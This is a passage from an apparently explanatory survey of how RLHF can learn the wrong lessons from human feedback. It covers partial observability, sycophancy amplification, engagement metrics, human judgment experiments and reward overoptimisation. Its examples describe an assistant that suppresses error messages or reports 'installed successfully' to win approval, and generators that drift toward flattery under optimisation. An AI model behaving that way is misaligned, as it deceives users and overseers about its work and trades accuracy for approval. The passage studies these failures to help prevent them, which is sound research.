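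The installation example is ambiguous in this way. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely and values both at 11. The evaluator would make the same choices if the ordinary installation were worth 1 and the one with errors switched off were worth 21, because the average is still 11. Developers who inferred the second pair of values would train the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

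In other cases there is no ambiguity, because the evaluator's choices and beliefs together determine every value. Lang and colleagues give an example in which the assistant can install NumPy, a library for numerical work, either quietly or with a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They simulated four settings of the two examples with an artificial evaluator. Standard RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in all four, while a version given the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

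In practice, it is hard to write down an evaluator's beliefs, because nobody reading a log assigns a probability to every possible history of the computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these histories with features, such as whether an answer is correct. The evaluator believes each feature is present to some degree. The value they give an output is the sum of these degrees, each weighted by how much they care about that feature.

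Suppose the only features are correctness and polish, and an evaluator assumes that every polished answer is correct and every clumsy one wrong. We can then infer the combined value of correctness and polish from the evaluator's choices, but not the value of each. One polished answer with an error the evaluator can spot is enough to separate the two. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs across all observations vary enough to span the combinations of features that can occur. This suggests choosing what to show evaluators so that their beliefs vary, which is a different aim from showing them unusual outputs.

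Developers do not need the evaluator's exact list of features either. They can use a model with a larger list if a linear formula can translate its features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré propose building such a list from the internal representations of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model, since researchers have found linear maps from these representations to concepts people recognise. They call the proposal preliminary and report no experiment. Lang and colleagues mention easier methods that avoid modelling beliefs, such as combining many judgments from people who do not see everything with a few from people who do, which are harder to obtain. Developers can also ask for feedback after the consequences of an output are known.

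### How a slight bias grows

Partial observability explains how a vote can go wrong. We can use the exact solution of the penalised objective to calculate how many wrong votes it takes to do damage. In that solution, training multiplies each output's old probability by exp(λ × reward), where λ = 1/β, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimisation for reward.

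As λ increases, the logarithm of an output's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. Let g be any trait of an output, such as its length or whether it flatters the user. Weighting the trait by these changes and averaging gives

d/dλ (average of g) = covariance of g and reward

with both the average and the covariance taken over the generator's current output. The trait becomes more common whenever it goes along with higher reward, whether or not evaluators were voting for it.

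Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's outputs are flattering, and these beat the others in 62 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. The covariance at the start is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, so the share of flattering outputs initially rises by about 8 percentage points per unit of λ. It rises fastest when half the outputs are flattering, at a β of about 0.36. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a much weaker bias.

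| β | Flattering share if flattery wins 62% of comparisons | Flattering share if flattery wins 52.5% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 40% |

Flattering outputs win only 62 per cent of their comparisons with other outputs, but training at β = 0.1 produces a generator that flatters almost always. If the developers instead drew pairs of outputs from the reference model and published each winner, the flattering share would rise only from 20 to 24 per cent. Training has a much larger effect because it maximises the predicted reward instead of reproducing the frequency of the votes. Every flattering output gains half a point of reward, and when β is low, that is enough to outweigh the penalty for a large departure from the reference model.

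### When agreement pays

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the covariance argument to a narrow form of it, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Light training increases this agreement whenever answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user.

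Under harder training, average rewards no longer predict the result, because the exponential weighting favours the few highest-scoring answers. In a hypothetical case, all corrections have a reward of 0, while 99 per cent of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the remaining 1 per cent score 2. Agreement scores lower on average. If it starts at 20 per cent of the output, it falls slightly at β = 1 but takes over almost completely at β = 0.1, because the rare high-scoring answers outweigh everything else. A developer who tested the generator after light training, at β = 1, would see sycophancy fall.

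Shapira and colleagues also note that training amplifies agreement already present in the generator's answers, so a generator that almost never agrees with false beliefs will hardly change. But with a reward gap of 0.5, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 148, which would raise the share of sycophantic answers from one in a thousand to about one in eight.

They then trace the reward gap back to the votes. If the Bradley-Terry model describes evaluators correctly, the average gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, so the kind of answer that wins more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose agreement wins 60 per cent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but the remaining correction is so clear that it beats agreement 99 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins about 54 per cent of all comparisons, yet corrections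 have the higher average reward. A few excellent corrections in the data can thus reverse the initial direction of training.

To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken hint from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of the wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then drew several answers to each question from an ordinary chat model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers made the selected answers more sycophantic on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

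They suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. This matters for deployed products, where users normally rate answers to their own questions. OpenAI used such ratings in its 2025 update of GPT-4o.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its level in the reference model. They also prove that, of all generators that meet this condition, the resulting one is closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the flattery example, the penalty is 0.5, equal to the reward gap, and the share of agreeing answers returns to 20 per cent. In the example with rare high-scoring answers, the penalty is about 1.54 at β = 0.1,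 even though corrections had the higher average reward. The generator can still learn which answers are better among those that agree and among those that correct.

Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. The correction only returns agreement to its original level, which may already be too high. It also requires a program that detects agreement. Detection is hard when users reveal their views through tone or framing, and training may exploit the program's mistakes. Most importantly, developers need to know which of the users' beliefs are false. When they know this, they could also reward accuracy directly. The correction is hardest to apply to questions that neither evaluators nor developers can check.

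### Choices that people would not endorse

An evaluator can see everything relevant and still react in a way that misrepresents what they want. A party guest may eat a whole bowl of crisps while wishing the host would take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of people browsing an online platform. The platform aims to benefit its users but sees only how long they stay.

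The model splits each user into a considered self and an impulsive self. The considered self gets an average value v from each item as long as its interest lasts, and after each item that interest survives with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of doing something else instead. With probability p, an item leads the impulsive self to take the next one automatically, whatever the considered self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The averages per visit are

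number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items that followed because the user could not stop. These extra items add to the platform's measure of success but subtract from the benefit. If the expected benefit is negative, the considered self does not visit.

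Suppose W is 1 and v is 4. A feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 keeps people for six items on average, five of which they wanted, and benefits them by 14. If the two probabilities are swapped, people still stay for six items on average, but they wanted only two of them and the benefit is 2. Visit lengths have the same distribution in both cases, because a visit is one stretch of interest followed by one stretch of compulsion, and the total doesn't show which stretch was longer. More data on visit lengths therefore would not distinguish the two feeds.

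Experiments on the platform can mislead its designers too. With v = 2 and q = 0.8, raising p from zero increases the average visit from five items towards ten, while the benefit falls from 5 towards zero. Each increase in p looks like an improvement until p passes 5/6, when users abruptly stop coming. More interesting content would have produced the same early gains. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest longer with less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

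People may also enjoy moreish content more on reflection, so it is not always worse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Platforms cannot confirm from engagement data that these conditions hold, so they need other evidence, such as surveys of how much time people had wanted to spend, or of whether satisfaction stops rising as visits get longer. Douglas Eck's half-joking idea of a viral app full of generated art and music would also need such evidence, because a catchy tune and a good one could hold users' attention equally well.

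*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about users who learn by trial which of several options works best. If an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a user mistakes a quarter of its failures for successes, it seems to that user to succeed 55 per cent of the time. The user's choices then follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 55 per cent of the time. An observer that sees only the choices can only guess which user it is watching, however long it watches.

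An observer that can intervene may do better if the bias depends on what the user already believes. In confirmation bias, people discount failures of an option they trust. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can make such an option fail repeatedly and see whether the user abandons it. An unbiased user eventually will, but a biased user who is confident enough probably won't. The test requires deliberately giving people bad results, and it reveals nothing about some biases that do not depend on belief. Whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone is still unknown.

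### Where the assumptions may fail

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators calculate expected values and choose between them with Bradley-Terry noise. They acknowledge that real people do not, but consider the assumption optimistic because less orderly evaluators should cause problems at least as bad. Their model is also optimistic in making the evaluator's observations depend only on events. A chatbot usually writes its own account of what it did, so it can report "installed successfully" without tampering with a log. The model is pessimistic in giving evaluators no way to ask questions or check for themselves, since people who use newly installed software will often find out whether it works.

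The amplification calculations assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data and training that reaches the exact solution. Developers who stop early would see less than 97 per cent flattery at β = 0.1. The flattery example also gives every output one of two rewards. If flattering answers tended to be worse in other ways that evaluators notice, their average reward might be no higher than other answers', and the covariance could disappear or change sign. Developers can measure the covariance for a particular reward model, so they can check the direction of the drift before training.

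The browsing model treats items as independent draws from a fixed supply and assumes that users can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. The independence assumption fits chatbot conversations poorly, because each answer responds to what the user has just written. The model also leaves out habits that strengthen with use. Finally, it treats the preferences a person holds on reflection as their real ones. That choice is as much philosophical as empirical, since someone who plans to watch only serious films may be wrong about what they would enjoy.

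In all these models except that of Biechy and colleagues, a person's values stay fixed and the person lacks only information or self-control. In Biechy and colleagues' model, users learn from experience, but what counts as success still does not change. None of the models covers a listener who will come to love a sound they dislike today, because even a perfect description of the listener's present beliefs would show only the dislike.

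## Experiments on how people judge what they are shown

Experiments with people cast doubt on the assumption that an evaluator's values stay fixed. Students gave the same invention different marks depending on an essay they had just written, and software practitioners revised their standards while grading.

An experimenter who calls a judgment wrong needs something to compare it with. The experimenter can check a researcher's prediction that an idea will work by trying the idea, but can compare a listener's dislike of a tune only with other reactions, such as the same listener's opinion a month later or a musician's opinion today. There may be good reasons to trust one reaction over another, but a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong in the way that a failed trial shows a prediction was wrong.

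### Uncertainty and a creative idea

Organisations and teachers often praise creativity but reject creative ideas and pupils. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) suggested in *The Bias Against Creativity* that people have a hidden dislike of creative ideas, which appears when they want to escape uncertainty. Novel ideas bring uncertainty because they may fail and nobody can be sure in advance how useful they are.

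In their first experiment, the researchers told 28 of the 73 participants that a random lottery might bring them extra payment, which had made people feel uncertain in a pilot study. The other 45 had no lottery. Everyone then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words. In one round, participants pressed the same key for creative words ("inventive", "novel") and unpleasant ones ("vomit", "agony"), and a different key for practical words and pleasant ones. In another round, the pairings were swapped. Someone who is faster when "inventive" shares a key with "vomit" presumably links the two more closely.

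Positive scores on this test mean a bias against creativity relative to practicality. The lottery group averaged 0.15 and the others −0.23. When Mueller and colleagues asked participants directly about their attitudes, the groups did not differ, and participants rated creativity about as highly as practicality.

In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates rated an actual idea, a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, cool the foot and reduce blisters. Before rating it, half wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and half argued that every problem has more than one. The "one solution" group gave the shoe 5.06 out of 7 for creativity and the other group gave it 5.76, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A separate 36 students, who had written no essay, had earlier given it 5.82, so the "one solution" essay seems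 to have lowered the rating, rather than the other essay raising it.

The evidence that hidden bias explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. When Mueller and colleagues took the word-sorting scores into account, the estimated difference between the groups shrank only from 0.64 to 0.56, so the hidden bias accounts for about an eighth of it. Arguing that problems have a single answer might make people doubt any one proposal for other reasons. The word-sorting test also measures only relative preference, so it can't distinguish a group that came to like practicality more from one that came to like creativity less.

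Mueller and colleagues suspect that asking gatekeepers for the single best idea causes the aversion. This would matter for RLHF, because raters pick the better of two outputs in every comparison. But the students in the experiment rated how creative one shoe was. They did not choose between ideas, or report whether they liked the shoe or would want a pair. Even the lower rating was on the creative side of the scale.

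### Predicting a hit at the circus

In *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well new acts would do with the public. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them created acts, 120 were managers and 42 did both, and Berg also recruited 150 laypeople. Each forecaster watched ten videos and estimated what percentage of the public would like the act, share the video and go to see the performance.

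To find out what the public thought, Berg had 13,248 people each watch one randomly selected video. They rated how much they enjoyed it, and could share it and give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

Creators forecast the success of other people's acts more accurately than managers or laypeople did. Managers were no better than laypeople, and Henrich Greve, editor of the journal that published the study, notes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* that laypeople were more accurate on one measure. Lee (2016) reported for Stanford's business school that much of the creators' advantage came from novel acts. Some of these flopped, but others were among the biggest successes, and managers tended to mark novel acts down in favour of conventional ones. Creators lost their advantage when they judged their own acts, which they overrated.

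The study has since gained a reputation for showing that audiences are bad judges of new work. In *Run It By Your Peers*, a passage from his book *Originals*, the psychologist Adam Grant writes that managers were 56 per cent more likely than creators to make serious misses, and "test audiences" were 55 per cent more likely. A serious miss meant ranking a strong, novel act at least five places too low among the ten, such as putting an act that belonged second in seventh place or lower. The percentages are relative, so if creators made this mistake with 10 in every 100 strong, novel acts, managers would make it with about 16.

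The study measured success by the enjoyment that 13,248 people reported after watching an act, so it could not have shown that these audiences judged badly. Grant's "test audiences" appear to be the 150 laypeople, who had to guess what other people would enjoy. The actual audience responded warmly to some very unusual acts that managers had undervalued. Developers who ask hired raters which answer users would prefer are also asking them to predict other people's reactions, whereas a user's own thumbs up is closer to the audience's reports of their own enjoyment.

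Popularity is still a narrow standard, because each viewer saw only one video, once. An act that people come to love on a third viewing would count as a failure, and a forecaster who recognized its promise would be scored as wrong.

The circus study could not show why creators forecast better, because nobody had assigned the professionals to their jobs at random. Most of the managers had been creators, so they did not lack creative experience. Berg therefore ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants generated product ideas and others described criteria for evaluating such ideas. All participants then ranked four products whose appeal he had already tested on consumers. Those who had generated ideas were more likely to rank the most appealing product first. Berg credits divergent thinking, the search for unusual connections that may be valuable.

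That comparison does not show whether generating ideas made people more open-minded or listing criteria made them less so. The best product was also highly novel, so anyone who liked novelty indiscriminately would have done well. To catch that error, the experiment would have needed a set in which the most novel product was the worst.

### Criteria drift

People who grade a language model's output may not be able to list their criteria in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a model's output. The tool proposes criteria, writes several candidate checks for each, collects the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on some outputs, and keeps the checks that best match the votes.

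Nine industry practitioners each used the tool for up to 40 minutes. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or organisations from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Five participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model tended to produce. For instance, two participants first rejected any list with an entry that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the lists varied, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns.

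People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. One of their participants said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Drift can be an improvement. One participant noticed that some outputs copied hashtags from the tweets while others turned "#Nike" into "Nike", which raised a question about the task that the participant had not considered. The two participants who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realised that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. The study had no independent standard for a good list, so there is no way to tell which.

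Drift in an evaluator's standards causes trouble for a reward model that gives each output one score. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 comparisons between a flawless but dull list and a lively one whose only flaw is a single common noun. The evaluator picks the flawless list in the first 50 comparisons, then relaxes the rule against common nouns and picks the lively list in the last 50. The best-fitting scores for the two lists are equal, even though the evaluator preferred one of them in every comparison.

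Screening evaluators for consistency wouldn't necessarily help. One participant twice gave a thumbs down to outputs they did not think were bad, to match earlier grades. A developer who judges evaluators by their consistency would count those two votes as good work.

People could interpret a criterion differently even when it stayed the same. All nine wanted to keep hashtags out of the lists. One meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" if the symbol was removed. The tool gave both people the same check, which looked for the symbol.

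The study had no comparison group, and its nine participants had answered a Twitter post about this problem and worked on one small task. It shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time. They compare graders to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as new errors turn up, and warn that any change to the model can cause more drift. RLHF changes the model in every round, so written criteria, which developers have tried as a remedy, would have to change too.

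### Looking at the same pictures again

Evaluators who grade for a long time see many outputs of the same kind. People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. If this happens regardless of quality, evaluators will gradually come to like whatever the generator produces most often.

James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, found the mere exposure effect with Impressionist paintings in 2003. He briefly showed undergraduates famous and lesser-known works, showing the lesser-known ones four times as often. These students then preferred the lesser-known works more often than students who had not seen them in class. His later essay, *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, also describes an experiment with Chinese characters. Seeing some of the characters made people like them more, and it also made people like new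 characters more, though to a smaller degree. If the same holds for prose or music, an evaluator could come to like a generator's whole style after seeing some of its output.

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings more. Participants repeatedly saw landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics have panned, and John Everett Millais, a respected English Pre-Raphaelite, and then said how much they liked them. Exposure reduced their liking for Kinkade's paintings but not for Millais's.

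Accounts differ on whether the participants came to like Millais's paintings more. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, they did. In a post for Oxford University Press, Meskin and his co-authors claimed only that the participants did not come to like his paintings less.

Meskin and colleagues concluded that the effect of repeated exposure depends on a work's artistic value. On this view, looking again lets people notice the flaws in a painting, and familiarity does not make up for them. If so, developers who use audience reactions to train a system could separate good outputs from merely catchy ones by showing them several times.

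Cutting objects that one painter cannot represent all bad art. He argues that the experiment needed at least two bad artists with similar results and at least two good ones to support a general conclusion, all from the same period so that style would not interfere. The two paintings that illustrate Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* date from 1892 and 2002. More participants had also heard of Millais than of Kinkade. In his own work, Cutting had compared pairs of pictures by the same artist with similar subjects, styles and colours. He accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art, but the experiment could also have picked up something specific to Kinkade.

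There is also a risk of circular reasoning. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, the post for Oxford University Press, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) propose a rough test in which a work is probably bad if people like it less after repeated exposure. They say they considered using the painter Armen Eloyan's work as bad art in a follow-up, but dropped him because they came to like his pictures. If researchers remove every supposedly bad painting that people come to like more with exposure, the remaining ones will confirm that people don't come to like bad paintings more.

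In the Eloyan story, four philosophers of art also came, by their own account, to enjoy pictures that they had first considered as examples of bad painting. This is a small, informal case of what Brian Eno predicted for distorted sound, and a vote taken at first sight would not have recorded their later enjoyment.

### Experts, makers and ordinary readers

The evidence is mixed on whether experts' years of exposure let them see at once what others learn to see slowly.

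In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty and colleagues compared prose by AI with prose by expert human writers, and readers preferred the AI's. Evidently, readers do not always prefer the work of skilled writers. Their preferences were a matter of taste, so no outside fact could prove them mistaken. Because the AI had learned from books, the study is also evidence about how well a generator can imitate, but it does not show what the AI could have learned from the readers.

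Among the circus professionals, long experience did not help managers beat laypeople, but still making things seems to have helped creators. The kind of expertise may therefore matter more than the amount. This fits earlier research cited by Mueller and colleagues, in which expert raters who were creative themselves were especially good at recognising creativity.

Berg found that creators' advantage over managers in judging ideas weakened when the creators had had poor ideas that succeeded with audiences anyway. Eck hoped that artists, and perhaps models, could learn from an audience's verdicts, but these creators may have learned the wrong lesson from a lucky success.

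When experts and laypeople have different tastes, what a generator learns depends on whose judgments it is trained on. For example, if experts preferred poem A to poem B 90 per cent of the time and lay readers only 30 per cent (invented numbers), the generator would learn to favour A from the experts and B from the lay readers.

| Panel | How often A wins | A's reward minus B's | Effect on the odds of A against B at β = 0.1 |
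|---|---|---|---|
| 10% experts, 90% lay readers | 36% | −0.58 | divided by about 315 |
| 50% experts, 50% lay readers | 60% | +0.41 | multiplied by about 58 |

Neither panel misreports anything. Training turns a staffing decision into a strong preference, and the result in both rows misrepresents one of the groups.

This averaging may disadvantage unusual work most. A creativity researcher interviewed in Contagious' *We already knew there's a bias against creativity* reported that as ideas become more novel, people disagree more about how useful they are. Researchers usually measure creativity by having several judges rate a work and relying on their agreement, but this researcher found that judges agreed more about less creative ideas. If half the evaluators love a strange melody and half detest it, it wins half its comparisons against a bland one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives both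 melodies the same score, although only the strange one has devoted listeners.

### Advice that pleases the person who asked

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, compared people's ratings of advice with how the advice affected them, whereas the studies above all compared a judge's opinion with other opinions. Participants received a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model's response to a conflict with another person, then rated the response and reported how willing they were to repair the conflict.

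In two of the paper's studies, people who had interacted with the sycophantic model rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return to it. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found this pattern across a broad population, which suggests that the risk isn't limited to vulnerable or technically naive users.

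This may be because the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, as an exploratory analysis of the responses found. Users can tell whether an answer is kind and clear, but they can easily overlook a missing point of view.

Products can easily record quality ratings, trust and return visits, and here all three rose together. Their agreement is weak evidence that the output was good, because they share a cause, which is that people enjoy being told they are right. A developer who checked one measure against the others would have been reassured without good reason.

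The study measured intentions, and people do not always do what they say they will. Being less willing to make peace is also not always worse, since someone who has been treated badly may be right not to apologise. A model that always urged reconciliation would give that person poor advice. The finding would be firmer for conflicts in which outsiders agree that the user was at fault.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

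Research ideas offer the clearest test of a first reaction because somebody can carry them out. Earlier studies had found that, in some settings, reviewers judged ideas from language models to be more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 expert researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to execute, written either by an expert or by a language model. They then compared reviewers' scores for the results with the scores the same ideas had received before execution.

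The AI ideas lost significantly more ground than the human ones on all four scores. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes.

| Score | AI ideas, change after execution | Human ideas, change after execution |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher on effectiveness than the human ones, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but that difference was not statistically significant. We can safely conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better. The study tested the models of its time, and later models may produce ideas that keep their scores better once tried. Its findings about the reviewers are less likely to become outdated.

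According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Si and colleagues attributed the gap to the ideas and to how people had judged them. They ruled out the possibility that the researchers who ran the projects had damaged the AI ideas by changing them or had replaced the planned evaluations with easier ones. Reviewers often have to speculate about whether a method will work when they see only the written idea, and they can hold the project to a stricter standard once results exist.

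The way the AI ideas were selected may have made them especially misleading. In the original study, a system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This ranking favors ideas that look good on paper. If half the variation in how good ideas look comes from error, then in the simplest statistical model, half of the winner's lead over a typical idea is also error. As more ideas compete, that lead grows, and so does the number of points by which the winner's score overstates its quality. RLHF puts similar pressure on a generator to produce output that looks good.

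The scores after execution are still opinions, though better informed. A paper can impress reviewers and turn out to be wrong years later. With 43 projects divided between the two sources, a few lucky or unlucky assignments could also move the averages noticeably. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the outcomes of execution, which would make this kind of evidence easier to get. Training such a model would require many executed projects, and each takes a researcher's time.

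### When a first reaction can be trusted

A first reaction is good evidence of how an output affects a person at that moment. A quick vote is less reliable the more the question depends on what will happen later. The circus audience only had to know whether it was enjoying itself. Reviewers of an untried research idea had to imagine the results of an experiment, and users with a conflict had to judge advice before living with the consequences. When users click a thumbs-up button, it is unclear whether they are rating their immediate experience or predicting how things will turn out.

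People in these experiments sometimes undervalued novelty and sometimes overvalued it, so the results don't support a simple rule. Uncertain students rated a creative shoe lower, and circus managers undervalued unusual acts. Research reviewers gave high marks to AI ideas that seemed novel and exciting but later lost their lead. Annotators who compare texts tend to favour the more typical one, which matters most once developers train a generator on their choices. A fixed bonus for novelty would have improved the judgments of circus acts but worsened those of research ideas.

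More exposure gives evaluators a better sense of the range of possible outputs. The practitioners who graded lists of names could not have written some of their criteria before seeing the failures that prompted them. The painting experiments had opposite results and used different methods, so it is unclear whether exposure also makes people tolerant of patterns that a generator repeats. A useful experiment would show evaluators a mixture of outputs with known faults and measure whether they miss more faults after a few hundred outputs than at the start.

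Expertise helps when evaluators need to notice something in the output itself, as it did for the trained listeners who distinguished Bach's music from a computer's. It helps less when the relevant facts lie elsewhere. The reviewers of research ideas first scored them before anyone had run the experiments, and the results later changed those scores. When a claim can be checked, waiting for the check is better than finding a more distinguished judge, though it is slower and usually costs more.

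A repair is harder to define for taste. Suppose listeners dislike a tune at first but love it by the tenth hearing. A developer could train on the tenth reaction, but that would mean choosing to serve the later taste. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same kind of choice when they treated preferences on reflection as the real ones. The tune's purpose can sometimes settle which reaction to use. Music for an advertisement has to work on the first hearing, while people who buy an album want one they won't tire of by the third.

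Many outputs call for judgments of both taste and fact. A biography has a style, which readers may like or dislike, and dates, which are right or wrong. If readers cast one vote on the whole biography, their enjoyment of the prose also raises the score of any false dates.

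## Experiments that train generators on people's reactions

Mistaken reactions matter more when they are used to train a generator than when they are only collected, because the trained generator produces more of whatever people reacted well to, even if they did so by mistake. The circus audience and the reviewers of research ideas judged work that nobody had tuned to their votes. Researchers have trained generators on reactions to drawings, folk tunes, reading questions, computer programs and chat. Some used real people's reactions, while others simulated them with programs.

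### Two early trials

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018), which Douglas Eck co-wrote, describes an early experiment of the kind he had proposed. The experiment used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a generator that turns a list of 128 numbers into a doodle of a cat, a crab or some other object.

1. In a pilot study, seven people rated 30 sketches while a program read their expressions through a webcam. Smiles went with higher ratings, and looks of sadness or concentration went with lower ones.
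2. Then 28 people looked at 334 sketches, and the program recorded how their faces responded.
3. The researchers trained one network to predict these responses from a sketch's 128 numbers, and another to adjust the numbers so that the predicted response improved.

In double-blind tests, viewers then saw sketches from the original and tuned generators in random order. Among 76 viewers, the tuned generator's sketches prompted significantly more amusement and less sadness. In a second test, 79 viewers compared pairs of sketches and preferred the tuned generator's 2,843 times to 1,770 (62 per cent). The second test is more convincing because the tuned generator had learned to draw cats with large smiling faces, and people may smile back at a smiling face whatever they think of the drawing.

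Viewers' facial expressions were a very noisy signal. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of a computer that draws, or at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen. A few hundred reactions were probably enough because the original generator often drew scribbles, so avoiding its worst drawings was a large improvement. The tuned version still drew only what Sketch RNN could already draw, so the reactions helped to select among existing possibilities, which is easier than finding new ones.

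*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes Gwern Branwen's less successful attempt with folk tunes. Between November 2019 and January 2020 he ran standard RLHF with himself as the only evaluator, starting from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model he had trained on tunes in a text notation. Over about 23 rounds he judged roughly 7,400 pairs, at about ten seconds per tune, which took more than 40 hours. In a final blind test he preferred the RLHF model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44 per cent (his page gives 46). Two equally good models would produce a result at least this far from half about one time in ten. The test doesn't show that training did harm, but it makes a large improvement very unlikely.

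Branwen mainly suspects that he had too few ratings, since some of OpenAI's text tasks had needed up to 60,000. He also compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI's evaluators compared different continuations of the same opening, which makes the reason for each choice clearer. He did not search systematically for good training settings. His script also marked broken tunes as losers without playing them. Those automatic results made up about 70 per cent of the recorded comparisons, so the reward model may have learned to spot faulty notation instead of dull music.

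He had more than 20 times as many judgments as Jaques and colleagues had sketches, so the number of reactions alone does not decide whether training works. Disagreement between listeners cannot explain the failure either, because he both trained the model and judged the result. His own taste may have drifted over the three months, but the more obvious problem was that the generator kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one or two notes for line after line. When he strengthened the KL penalty, the collapse came later and more suddenly.

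### Overoptimisation

Branwen's one-note tunes look like an extreme case of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while the output gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised generators against the smaller models and tracked the gold score along the way.

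They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the generator unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to each request. Both times the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, although the smaller reward model's score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, these formulas fit the curves:

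gold score under best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

gold score under reinforcement learning = d × (a − b × log d)

In both formulas, a measures the early gain and b measures how quickly it wears off. Both values depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out an example with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25.

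| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | Gold score of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
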